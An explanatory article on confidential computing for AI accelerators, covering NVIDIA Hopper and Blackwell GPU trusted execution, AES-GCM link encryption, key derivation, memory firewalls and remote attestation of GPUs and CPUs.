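# Confidential computing on AI accelerators, from single GPUs to multi-chip clusters

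## What does confidential computing protect on an AI chip, and from whom?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for running a program on someone else's machine without letting the machine's owner read or alter the program or its data. They also let a remote user check which program is running. Processor makers first built these techniques into CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every server. NVIDIA brought them to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, with its Hopper generation in 2023. They are useful for AI because a hospital that wants a model to read patient records usually has to send them to a machine it does not own, and the company that trained the model has often rented that machine from a cloud provider.

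### What ordinary encryption leaves open

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, or in use by a processor. Encryption is routine for the first two states. Disk encryption prevents a thief from reading a stolen drive, and Transport Layer Security, the protocol behind secure websites, hides a prompt as it crosses the internet. Neither protects data during computation. A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and an ordinary processor can do this only with unencrypted numbers, so the server decrypts the prompt into memory. Anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can then copy the prompt.

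Homomorphic encryption avoids this by allowing arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers. In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic judged it not yet mature enough for inference (running a trained model on new inputs) at the scale and speed AI services need. Homomorphic encryption also cannot show by itself that the machine performed the right operations, as the Confidential Computing Consortium pointed out in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022).

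In confidential computing, the processor decrypts data only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that defines terms for the field, requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from reading the data inside it, changing that data, or changing the code that works on it. Outsiders include the operating system, the hypervisor, the administrators and the owner of the building. The isolation has to be enforced by hardware because every layer of software depends on the layer beneath it, so a protection inside the operating system cannot stop a hostile hypervisor.

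On CPUs, the relevant TEE is the confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), which Intel offers as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. An encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts whatever the VM writes to its private memory, using a temporary key unique to that VM. The host (the machine's operating system, hypervisor and management controllers) can still start and stop the VM, but if it reads the VM's private memory, it gets ciphertext.

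These protections don't stop software inside the TEE from misusing data. If the inference software logs every prompt and sends the log elsewhere, the hardware still protects that software like any other. Users therefore need to know which software is running, as well as where it is running.

### Who wants what hidden, and from whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify three parties to an inference. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret, and the data owner wants to keep the prompt and the answer secret. The operator, usually a cloud company, wants to host the service and be able to assure the other two that it can't see their secrets. All three also have to trust the chip maker, which takes no part in the transaction but makes the hardware that protects these secrets and vouches for it.

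In practice, several parties may share one role, or one party may hold several. Cohere's *Security Model*, which documents the AI company's encrypted inference product, distinguishes the infrastructure provider, the serving software, the model provider and the company that runs the service. The product is meant to keep readable prompts from all of them. When a developer runs its own data centre, it is both model owner and operator, so the protection is against a rogue employee or an intruder with an employee's access.

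Private inference is the most familiar use. To the data owner, it should work like an end-to-end encrypted conversation with the model. Cohere's client software, for example, encrypts each request with keys that originate inside the TEE, and nothing outside the TEE can decrypt it. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the data owner still has to trust the model owner unless they can verify the inference software and follow where it sends the data.

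The second use protects the weights from whoever runs the machine, so a developer can place a model in a rented data centre or on a customer's premises without handing over a copy. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes one way to do this. The weights can be stored on the device in encrypted form, and the owner's server sends the decryption key only after the device has shown that it is in an acceptable state. A system may protect the weights without providing private inference, or the reverse.

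A third use is proof to an outsider, which *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes for safety testing, where an auditor may not want to reveal the test questions and a developer will not reveal the model. Both load their secrets into TEEs, the test runs there, and the signed result goes to a public registry. The integrity of the code matters at least as much as secrecy here, because a forged result would make the audit useless even if no weights leaked. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish similar facts by mathematics alone, but *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes their computational overhead as prohibitive and TEEs as the efficient alternative.

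### The hardware between a prompt and its answer

A prompt that reaches an AI server goes first to the CPU and its memory. The memory modules plug into sockets on the motherboard, so the wires between them and the CPU are exposed. The data then crosses PCIe, the standard link for attaching devices, to a GPU. The GPU package contains thousands of small arithmetic cores and, beside them, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

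A disk or network card can handle ciphertext without decrypting it, but a GPU has to compute on the data it receives. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an outside analysis of NVIDIA's system, stresses that code and data must therefore end up as plaintext in the GPU's own memory. Encryption can protect them as they cross PCIe. Once they are in GPU memory, NVIDIA's chips use access barriers and a few dedicated security engines to keep the host out.

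Most AI servers hold several GPUs. NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link, connects the GPUs, and switch chips called NVSwitches route the traffic between them. The standard Hopper server has eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, and newer systems extend NVLink across a whole rack. Network cards and switches join servers into clusters, often with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory without involving the other machine's CPU. Each server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection. Technicians can use it to reach nearly everything in the machine, even when the main system is down.

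Large models need many of these GPUs because they don't fit in the memory of one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, and each H100 in the server that Gu and colleagues used has 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so its weights alone need 13 such GPUs, or 25 at two bytes per parameter. An eight-GPU server has 640 gigabytes in total, and the model also needs working memory for every conversation in progress. Chips with more memory reduce the number needed, but a model this large still needs more than one.

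When a model spans several chips, data travels between them constantly. Tensor parallelism, a common arrangement, splits every layer of the model across GPUs, which then have to combine their partial results. Anyone who can read the links between the GPUs can read these intermediate results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between accelerators out of their analysis and treated the accelerator as a single device. That is a reasonable start, but it omits much of the hardware that a frontier model runs on.

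### Checking a machine from a distance

Attestation gives users who cannot see the machine the evidence they need about it, in the form of a signed hardware statement of which device, firmware and configuration are present. The statement is based on measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of firmware, software or configuration, which is a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the input changes.

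Measurements build up in a chain as the machine starts. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system kernel. Each link depends on the one before, and the chain has to begin with something that nobody measured, called the root of trust. One definition in the *roots of trust* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a starting point that people trust implicitly. On an NVIDIA GPU, the root of trust is circuitry on the chip and a key that the factory fuses into the chip.

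The verifier sends the trusted hardware a fresh random number, or nonce. The hardware signs its measurements together with the nonce and sends back the signed report. The verifier then checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the measurements match known good values, and that the nonce is the one it just sent. Without the nonce, an operator could record a clean report and present it later from a compromised machine. The report describes the machine only at the moment of signing, a limit the Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the report's value also depends on the TEE's implementation, up-to-date reference values and the vendor's own attestation service.

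The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Cohere lists the CPU and its firmware, the GPU and its firmware, an Intel service that checks the attestation, the process that builds the software image, the containers inside the VM and their policy, and the customer's own computer. Some of the vendor firmware is closed source. Attestation can prove that it is genuine and which version it is, but customers cannot read the code to judge its quality. Gu and colleagues add that the GPU's trusted computing base also includes the confidential VM, because the VM holds the secrets before they reach the GPU and has full power to configure it. An attacker who breaks into the VM can therefore get those secrets without attacking the GPU.

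### One message under AES-GCM

Authenticated encryption protects the data that crosses the untrusted links. It hides a message and lets the receiver detect any change to it. NVIDIA uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. AES is a cipher that uses a secret key to turn any 128-bit block into another block that looks random. GCM is a method for applying AES to longer messages, which Dworkin (2007) set out in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*. It takes the key, the message and an initialization vector (IV), normally a 96-bit number that must never repeat under the same key. It produces a ciphertext and a tag, a checksum that nobody can compute without the key.

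Suppose a confidential VM sends a GPU the 16 characters "Give 10mg daily." as message number 41. Both sides hold the key, and both use the message count as the IV. Write P for the message, which fills exactly one block, and E(41, i) for the AES encryption of a block made of the IV 41 and a small counter i. Let H be the AES encryption of a block of zeros, and L a block that records the message length. The sender computes the ciphertext C and the tag T:

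C = P ⊕ E(41, 2)

T = C·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ E(41, 1)

The symbol ⊕ denotes a bit-by-bit comparison of two strings that gives 1 where they differ, and the dot denotes multiplication in a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements. The receiver recomputes the tag T from the ciphertext that arrived. If the result matches the tag sent with the message, the receiver releases the message. Otherwise, it reports only that the check failed.

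The first formula alone would protect poorly against someone on the link tampering with the message, because flipping a bit of C flips the same bit of P. In the standard character code "1" and "9" differ by one bit, so an attacker who guessed the wording could turn 10mg into 90mg without knowing the key. The tag prevents this because flipping the bit changes the correct tag by D·H², where D is the block with just that bit set, and the attacker does not know H. A blind guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. Shorter tags are easier to guess, and NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announces that the revised standard will drop those under 96 bits.

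In a replay attack, the attacker records C and T and sends them again later, unchanged. Dworkin warns that GCM alone does not stop this, because the tag is genuine and a receiver that accepted the IV supplied with the message would accept the copy too. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the receiver in NVIDIA's scheme ignores the sender's IV and uses its own count. After accepting message 41, the receiver expects 42 and computes the next tag with E(42, 1), so a replayed message 41 fails the check. Deleting a message or moving it out of order also causes a mismatch in the count.

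The construction is secure only if an IV never repeats under the same key. If a sender encrypts two one-block messages with the same key and IV, an eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts and the two tags to cancel the E terms. This gives C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂, which leaks information about both messages, and T₁ ⊕ T₂ = (C₁ ⊕ C₂)·H², in which H is the only unknown. The eavesdropper can then solve for H and forge tags. Dworkin considers IV uniqueness almost as important as key secrecy. NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the IVs run out.

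### What NVIDIA undertakes to stop

Nertney and Mandakolathur list five kinds of attack the design is meant to withstand. Software attacks are a broad category. Gu and colleagues assume an adversary who controls the boot firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor, and who can flash new firmware onto the GPU or detach it and assign it to another VM. Cryptographic attacks target the ciphers and protocols. In a software rollback, the operator reinstalls an old firmware version that has a genuine signature and a known vulnerability. Data rollback and replay attacks present old data as current, as in the example of message 41.

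The remaining item is "basic physical attacks", which the Consortium says include reading out chilled memory modules, monitoring a bus and plugging a hostile device into an existing port. NVIDIA's stated goal is that an attacker should learn nothing from PCIe or the CPU's memory bus by using an interposer, a device inserted into a connection to observe or alter its signals. Researchers have since built interposers that attack the memory bus with some success. "Sophisticated" physical attacks, which need long or invasive access, are out of scope. One example is scraping a chip open and probing it under an electron microscope. Gu and colleagues include tapping the HBM inside the GPU package in this class, and consider it difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

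Denial of service is also out of scope, because the operator can always turn the machine off. If that happens, the user loses the service, but their secrets should stay protected because the keys disappear when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets.

Neither heading of NVIDIA's list includes side channels, which reveal secrets through timing, power use or similar traces. In confidential mode, however, NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters and limits the management controller to basic health readings. Cohere explicitly names side channels as a residual risk, along with the size and timing of messages, which encryption does not hide.

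How well these protections work depends on the attacker. The Consortium aims to make attacks by the operator uneconomic, but concedes that a state may weigh the costs and benefits differently. NVIDIA's boundary looks adequate on paper for protecting private inference from a curious cloud employee. Protecting weights is harder. For models with dangerous capabilities, a RAND report cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommends defences against leading state-backed groups and, at the top level, the most capable states, and it requires TEEs that resist physical attack. Such an attacker might well have sole access to the machine for months, a situation that NVIDIA's threat model leaves out.

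## How does a single GPU keep its host out?

An ordinary GPU gives the host almost complete access. Administrators can read its control registers, change its settings and copy the contents of its memory. This makes maintenance easier, but it also means the GPU can't keep data secret from them. Removing that access requires changes deep inside the chip, and for several years the people most interested in making those changes could not make them.

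### Designs that came before the products

Gu and colleagues trace the research back to two systems. In 2018, Volos and colleagues presented Graviton, which would have modified the GPU's command processor, which receives work from the driver and passes it to the rest of the chip. In 2019, Jang and colleagues presented HIX, which instead changed the interconnect between the CPU and its devices.

Data centres could not deploy Graviton or HIX on their existing servers. Graviton needed a modified GPU, and its designers could only evaluate it by emulation because outsiders cannot alter NVIDIA's proprietary hardware and firmware. HIX was meant for ordinary GPUs but needed new hardware outside them, and it did not protect against an attacker who tapped the PCIe link or the GPU's memory. Other researchers then tried using software alone. SAGE used an enclave on an Intel CPU to check the state of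 the GPU, and Honeycomb analysed each GPU program for unsafe behaviour before loading it.

As the manufacturer, NVIDIA could change the chip itself, and it started from a feature its GPUs already had, a protected memory area for copy-protected films. An engine that read decoded frames from this area could not write them anywhere else. NVIDIA adapted this feature for the A100, the generation before Hopper, and called it Ampere Protected Memory. Microsoft offered it to cloud customers in a limited preview in 2022, according to *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023). It hid a customer's data but not their code, and it could not stop the host from tampering with either. The H100 was the first GPU to hide both and protect both from tampering.

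### Four kinds of engine

Several small engines on the H100 do the security work, separately from the thousands of cores that do the arithmetic. Three of them are microcontrollers, which are simple processors with their own firmware. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that follows it. The GPU System Processor (GSP) runs the software that manages the GPU's memory and other resources. The Secure Processor (SEC2) checks and decrypts commands and wipes memory. The copy engines move data into and out of the GPU, and their AES hardware encrypts or decrypts it on the way.

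NVIDIA's accounts differ on which engine sets up confidential mode and handles attestation. Gu and colleagues note that the 2023 talk assigned both jobs to the FSP, while NVIDIA's patents assign them to SEC2. They suspect that NVIDIA moved the work from one engine to the other as the design evolved, and argue that the difference does not affect security because customers have to trust both engines anyway. That is fair from a customer's point of view, but the difference matters more to a researcher looking for the code that handles the GPU's secret identity key. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, a user asked how the copy engines and SEC2 work together. The reply was that these are internal names and that the company does not document them further.

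### Starting the GPU

The untrusted host sets the GPU's confidential mode by writing to a small memory chip attached to the GPU. This is safe because the GPU's attestation report records the mode, so a user who checks the report can see whether the host left the protection off. In addition to "on" and "off", a developer mode re-enables the performance counters, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

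A new protection setting takes effect only when the GPU resets. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the GPU's firmware first wipes the memory and all internal state, then sets up a firewall against the host, and only then opens the PCIe link. If the host switches protection off during a session, it therefore gets an unprotected GPU that holds no data from that session.

The FSP boots from read-only code on the chip. Some boards also carry an external security controller that independently checks the FSP's firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver on Ampere GPUs had to extract code from the GPU's firmware and guide two engines through several stages. On Hopper and Blackwell, the FSP finishes its secure boot before the driver loads, and the driver only has to send it a message.

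That message starts the GSP, whose firmware comes with the driver as two signed files, a small loader and a much more capable resource manager. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the steps:

1. The driver, running inside the confidential VM, places both files in shared memory, because the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory.
2. It sends the FSP the loader's address, together with its hash, signature and public key.
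3. The FSP copies the loader, checks the signature and lets the loader run.
4. The loader sets aside some GPU memory, copies the resource manager into it and checks that file too.
5. The GSP starts executing the resource manager.

The host can tamper with both files while they are in shared memory, but an altered file fails the signature check. The FSP checks its own copy of the loader, so the host cannot swap in a different one afterwards.

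In another developer forum thread, a user asked whether SEC2 is the root of trust, and an NVIDIA engineer gave the sequence as external controller, FSP, GSP, then SEC2. Nobody outside NVIDIA can observe how the GSP hands over to SEC2. The order of those two may be reversed on Blackwell, because Gu and colleagues found driver code that starts the GSP through SEC2.

### Agreeing on keys across a hostile link

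The driver and the GPU now need shared secret keys, but their only connection runs through the host. They use SPDM, the standard protocol for authenticating a device and setting up a session with it, which relies on a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In the textbook version, both sides start with the same large prime p and number g. The driver generates a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, and the GPU generates a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p. Both messages pass through the host, but it has no practical way to compute gᵃᵇ mod p from them.

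The host could still sit in the middle, running one key exchange with the driver and another with the GPU. To prevent this, the GPU uses a certificate and its fused key to prove to the driver that it is a genuine NVIDIA GPU. Once the driver and GPU share a master secret, they derive all the session keys from it. Gu and colleagues found 44 session keys on an H100.

| Engine | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
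|---|---|---|
| GSP | Requests and replies between the driver and the GSP, one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers between the driver and the GSP, one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults, one key for each of two kinds of fault | 2 |
| SEC2 | Commands and data sent to SEC2, with an encryption key and a signing key each for user mode and kernel mode | 4 |
| SEC2 | Commands to wipe memory, with an encryption key and a signing key | 2 |
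| Eight copy engines | Data moving in and out, with one key per direction for user mode and the same for kernel mode | 32 |

User mode here means the part of NVIDIA's software that runs inside an application, mainly CUDA, the company's platform for GPU programs. Kernel mode means the drivers in the VM's operating system. The eight copy engines are logical. They schedule work for the physical engines, which move the data.

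Each direction has its own key so that the two message counts can't produce the same IV under one key, as they would if both sides shared a key and started counting from zero. Separate keys also prevent the host from sending the driver's own ciphertext back to it as if it came from the GPU. Within one copy engine, several channels (queues of work) do share keys, but each channel keeps its own counts, so the software must ensure that their IVs never overlap.

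SEC2's six keys all protect traffic towards the GPU, because SEC2 can decrypt but cannot encrypt. Its signing keys are for HMAC, a keyed hash that shows a message came from someone with the key but does not hide the message. For example, the commands that wipe memory are signed but not encrypted. The driver also derives an encryption key for these commands, but Gu and colleagues found that the driver never uses it.

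Some GPUs cannot replace these keys during a session. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) lists key rotation as unsupported on the B200, its Blackwell data-centre chip, so a long session on that release would keep the same keys throughout.

### The firewall and the protected region

A CPU normally reaches a PCIe device through base address registers (BARs), which make parts of the device appear as ordinary memory addresses. BAR0 on the H100 is a 16-megabyte window onto the GPU's control registers, and other windows give access to its memory. In confidential mode, a circuit called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of the registers, and the firewall blocks access to protected memory.

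Gu and colleagues measured how much the decoupler hides, using a program that simulates a hostile host by reading all of BAR0 four bytes at a time, or about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads (roughly 333,000 locations) returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 locations did, and 99.78% of the reads returned zero. NVIDIA says the remaining registers are needed to manage the GPU, for instance to reset it, but has not published what each one does. The experiment did not test which registers the host can still write to, and a zero might mean either a hidden register or an empty address.

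The firewall protects most of the GPU's memory as a single area, the compute protected region. Neither the host nor other GPUs on the NVLink network can read or write it. A small part of the memory remains outside this region for data that is already encrypted, such as command buffers.

The barrier also works in the other direction. The compute engines, which run the customer's program, can use only memory inside the protected region, and trying to access an address outside it causes a fault. Without this rule, a bug in a CUDA program could write a patient's record to memory the host can read. Only the copy engines may move data out of the region, and their hardware encrypts it.

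The CPU similarly divides a confidential VM's memory into private and shared pages. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Intel's and AMD's hardware lets devices access only the shared pages. This also protects the VM from a malicious GPU. On Microsoft's AMD servers, private pages are below a fixed address boundary and shared pages are above it.

The VM cannot write into the GPU's protected memory, and the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so all data between them has to pass through a bounce buffer, a piece of shared memory that holds only encrypted data. TDISP, a newer standard for attaching devices directly to a confidential VM, would remove the need for this buffer.

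### How commands get in

The commands sent to the GPU are sensitive, like the data, because they contain memory addresses and show which operations the program performs. Normally, the driver writes commands into a buffer that the GPU can read and puts a pointer to them in a queue. In confidential mode, the queues for the copy engines are inside the protected region, which prevents the host from tampering with them but also prevents the driver from writing to them. A copy engine could fetch and decrypt new commands, but only after receiving a command to do so.

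The driver reaches the protected region through SEC2, which accepts commands from shared memory if the driver has signed them. Gu and colleagues worked out the procedure by adding logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, including the one for unified virtual memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically. At start-up, the unified virtual memory driver sends signed commands to SEC2 that set up 16 launch channels in the protected region, each with a partner channel.

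Each launch channel alternates between a fixed instruction and a variable one. The fixed instruction fetches the next variable instruction from shared memory and decrypts it. The variable instruction then decrypts the driver's actual commands, such as an update to the GPU's page tables, and starts them on another copy engine. The partner channel then advances the launch channel to the next cycle, which starts with the fixed instruction again. Once this cycle is running, the driver only has to leave encrypted commands in shared memory. The copy engines also encrypt the signals that report when the work is done. However, SEC2's own completion signals are unprotected, which is one of several gaps that Gu and colleagues found along these paths.

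CUDA's part of the system is harder to study because NVIDIA has not published its source code. Gu and colleagues assume that CUDA submits work in a similar way.

### Sending a block of weights and getting a result

Suppose the VM's private memory contains a table of 4,096 by 4,096 model weights at one byte each, or 16 megabytes in all. The GPU has to multiply this table by a list of numbers already on the GPU, which gives 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, or 8 kilobytes. If the software uses copy engine 3, the keys are `lce3_h2d_user` for data going from the host's side to the device and `lce3_d2h_user` for data coming back.

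| Step | Who encrypts or decrypts, and with which key | What the host can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The weights are in the VM's private memory | The CPU's memory controller encrypts them with the VM's memory key | Ciphertext, at most |
| 2. The driver copies them to the bounce buffer | NVIDIA's driver, running on the CPU inside the VM, encrypts them with `lce3_h2d_user` | 16 megabytes of ciphertext, the tags and the time |
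| 3. The weights cross PCIe | Copy engine 3 fetches them, checks the tags and decrypts them with `lce3_h2d_user` into the protected region | The same ciphertext |
| 4. The GPU multiplies | Nobody: the compute engines work on plaintext | No data, because the firewall blocks access |
| 5. The result leaves the GPU | Copy engine 3 encrypts it with `lce3_d2h_user` and writes it to the bounce buffer | 8 kilobytes of ciphertext, the tags and the time |
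| 6. The result reaches the VM | The driver checks the tags and decrypts it with `lce3_d2h_user` into private memory, where the VM's memory key protects it again | Ciphertext, at most |

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud confirm this route in both directions. Gu and colleagues partly inferred exactly which keys it uses. They replaced CUDA's encryption library with a modified version and saw CUDA obtain the copy engines' user-mode keys, but they could not follow the copy itself through the closed-source code.

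The host fully controls the bounce buffer, so it can change or delete the data there. Changing the weights between steps 2 and 3 makes the tag check fail, and deleting them stops the program. Neither action reveals the weights to the host or lets it make the GPU compute with wrong ones.

The GPU's copy engine encrypts outgoing data with dedicated AES hardware, but the CPU has to encrypt incoming data in software. Verma and Drean (2026) identify this encrypted transfer path as the main source of lost speed in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, a study from Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential AI services.

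Most CUDA programs run unchanged because the driver handles the encryption. One exception is programs that call `cudaHostRegister`, which normally gives the GPU direct access to memory that the program has already allocated. In a confidential VM that memory is private, so the function cannot work, and NVIDIA's release notes list it as incompatible.

### Wiping the memory on release

When a program frees GPU memory in confidential mode, the driver uses SEC2 to clear it instead of the copy engine used in normal operation. The driver splits the area into chunks and sends SEC2 a signed command for each. SEC2 checks the signature, fills the chunk with zeros and signals that it has finished. After the last chunk, SEC2 also flushes the caches so that no old data remains there.

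The end of a session is the more dangerous moment, because the GPU goes back to the host and then perhaps to another customer. The driver can load only once per GPU boot. After the VM shuts down, the GPU stays locked until it is reset. The reset starts the same sequence as before, and the PCIe windows stay closed until the firmware has wiped everything. A host cannot skip the wipe by attaching the GPU to a new VM, because the new driver could not open a session. The once-per-boot rule is a small inconvenience for legitimate users. NVIDIA's driver usually shuts down when no program is using the GPU, which in confidential mode would destroy the session keys, so customers have to run it in persistent mode, which keeps it loaded.

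### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

In step 4 of the example, the weights are in HBM as plaintext, which is undisputed for the H100. NVIDIA considers HBM safe from common physical tools such as interposers because it has no socket or exposed wire to attach one to, so the company left the memory unencrypted.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the B100, a Blackwell chip, introduces encryption for both HBM and NVLink. Verma and Drean write that Blackwell adds encryption between GPUs but leaves data in HBM and the GPU's cores unencrypted.

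The second account is much better supported. Chrapek and colleagues cite no source for their statement about HBM, and the only GPU they tested was an H100. Verma and Drean tested B300 servers and found almost no slowdown in computation once the data was on the GPU, as one would expect from plaintext memory, but a fast enough encryption circuit might give the same result.

NVIDIA's documents suggest that the B200 and B300 do not encrypt their HBM. The August 2025 release notes describe confidential mode for two Blackwell products, the RTX PRO 6000 and the B200. The RTX PRO 6000 is a server card with memory chips outside the GPU package, and the notes state that traffic between the GPU and this memory is encrypted. The B200 entry has no such statement. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a later NVIDIA post promoting the security of the B200 and B300, lists NVLink encryption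 as a feature but does not mention HBM. The post would probably have mentioned HBM encryption if the chips had it.

HBM on the B200 and B300 is almost certainly unencrypted, although none of these documents says so outright. On all its chips, NVIDIA appears to encrypt memory outside the package and rely on access control for memory inside it. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur seems to suggest otherwise when it mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". But this is probably loose wording, because the sentence covers Hopper as well as Blackwell, and Hopper's HBM is certainly plaintext.

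Leaving GPU memory unencrypted lets the GPU use it at full speed, but the secrecy of the weights then depends entirely on the firewall and the firmware that configures it. If a flaw in either let the host read the protected region, the host would get usable weights, whereas a similar flaw in a CPU's access controls might expose only ciphertext. Plaintext memory also has no cryptographic tags, so an attacker who could write to it could alter a model without causing an error.

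A physical attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections to the HBM while the GPU was running, because the HBM loses its data when the power goes off. The attempt would probably destroy the chip, which should deter a thief with access to one server, but a state with a warehouse full of GPUs could afford to ruin many before one attempt worked.

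## How does a remote user check the GPU?

Model weights sit unencrypted in an H100's memory, so their owner needs to know that the firewall is on and the firmware is genuine before sending the weights to the GPU. The GPU's attestation report gives evidence of both. The verifier that checks the report can run inside the confidential VM or on a remote server. Gu and colleagues worked out the steps of this check by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools.

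### From the fused key to NVIDIA's root

The verifier generates a 32-byte nonce, which the GPU must include in its report. The verifier then collects five certificates, each containing a public key and a signature from whoever vouches for that key.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Whose key signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | The GPU's own identity key |
| Device identity | The GPU | NVIDIA's provisioning authority |
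| Provisioner | The driver | The authority for that GPU model |
| Model | The driver | NVIDIA's root authority |
| Root | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | NVIDIA's root authority |

Each H100 has a unique 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair that identifies it. NVIDIA burns the private key into the chip's fuses and keeps the public key to issue the device identity certificate.

The GPU signs reports with a second key pair, the attestation key, which it derives at startup from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Changing the measured firmware therefore changes the attestation key. If a faulty firmware version leaks its attestation key, the repaired version gets a different one, and a verifier can reject the old version.

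The verifier needs its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could forge the whole chain. An attacker could create a root key, use it to sign a false model certificate, and continue signing certificates down to one for a GPU that does not exist. Every signature in that chain would be valid. But the forged chain fails when the verifier substitutes the real root certificate, because NVIDIA's root key never signed the certificate below it.

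A genuine chain could still belong to a GPU that NVIDIA no longer trusts, for instance because someone has extracted its key. The verifier therefore uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. In a sample result for Blackwell GPUs from Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, the GPUs' certificates expire on 31 December 9999 (Intel, 2026), so revocation is in practice the only way to retire one.

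### Comparing the report with the expected values

If the certificates pass, the verifier requests the report, which has 64 records with one measurement each. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU board). Hashing every register and all memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA chose registers that show whether confidential mode is set up correctly.

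The verifier checks the report's signature and nonce, then downloads two files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version. NVIDIA generates these values when it builds each driver and VBIOS, according to its *Introduction* to the download service. The files have their own signatures and certificates, and the verifier again supplies the root certificate.

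It then compares each measurement with the values the files allow. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state, but the cause need not be an attack. Besides developer mode, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists unsupported software versions as a possible cause.

As one defence against software rollback, NVIDIA can also revoke the certificate behind a set of reference values. Users then have to switch to another driver or VBIOS version. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the status of the reference values for each firmware version and notes that Hopper servers in confidential mode with firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

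If every check succeeds, software in the VM can set the GPU to its ready state, which allows CUDA programs to run. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS examined this process on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and H100s. It found that the VM had to set the ready state again after every reboot, and that the attestation report did not record this state. A remote user therefore cannot tell from the report whether the software waited for the checks to finish.

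### Why the CPU has to attest too

A GPU can pass attestation even when someone has modified the software that controls it. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user loaded an altered version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, and attestation still succeeded. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver itself.

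That driver holds the session keys, so a malicious version could give them to the host. It could also present a report from a different GPU.

The CPU's own signed report, called a quote, fills this gap. On an Intel server, the quote contains hashes of Intel's TDX module, the VM's initial firmware and the software the VM loads as it boots. It can also cover NVIDIA's driver if the VM verifies the disk that holds it. Linux can do this with dm-verity, which checks each block it reads against known hashes. Intel advises customers to attest both the CPU and the GPU because a GPU alone is not a complete TEE.

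The quote also has a 64-byte field that the VM can fill with data of its choice. CENSUS used this field to tie the quote to an encrypted connection:

1. The client sends the VM a nonce.
2. The VM creates a key pair and a certificate, and gets a quote whose free field covers the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks that the quote's signature leads to Intel's root, that the measurements match known good values, and that the nonce and the hash are correct.
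4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server is using the same certificate.
5. Software in the VM generates a second nonce, attests the GPU and returns the signed result for the client to check.
6. The client uploads its workload to the same server.

Without the certificate hash, an operator could forward a genuine VM's quote to the client and receive the upload on another machine. The VM supplies the nonce in step 5, so the client has to trust the VM's software to run the GPU check properly. This is reasonable only because step 3 identified that software.

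### Releasing the key to the weights

A server called a key broker holds the decryption key for a model's encrypted weights. It checks the evidence from the CPU and the GPU, and sends the key only if both pass. NVIDIA describes checking the evidence before releasing the key.

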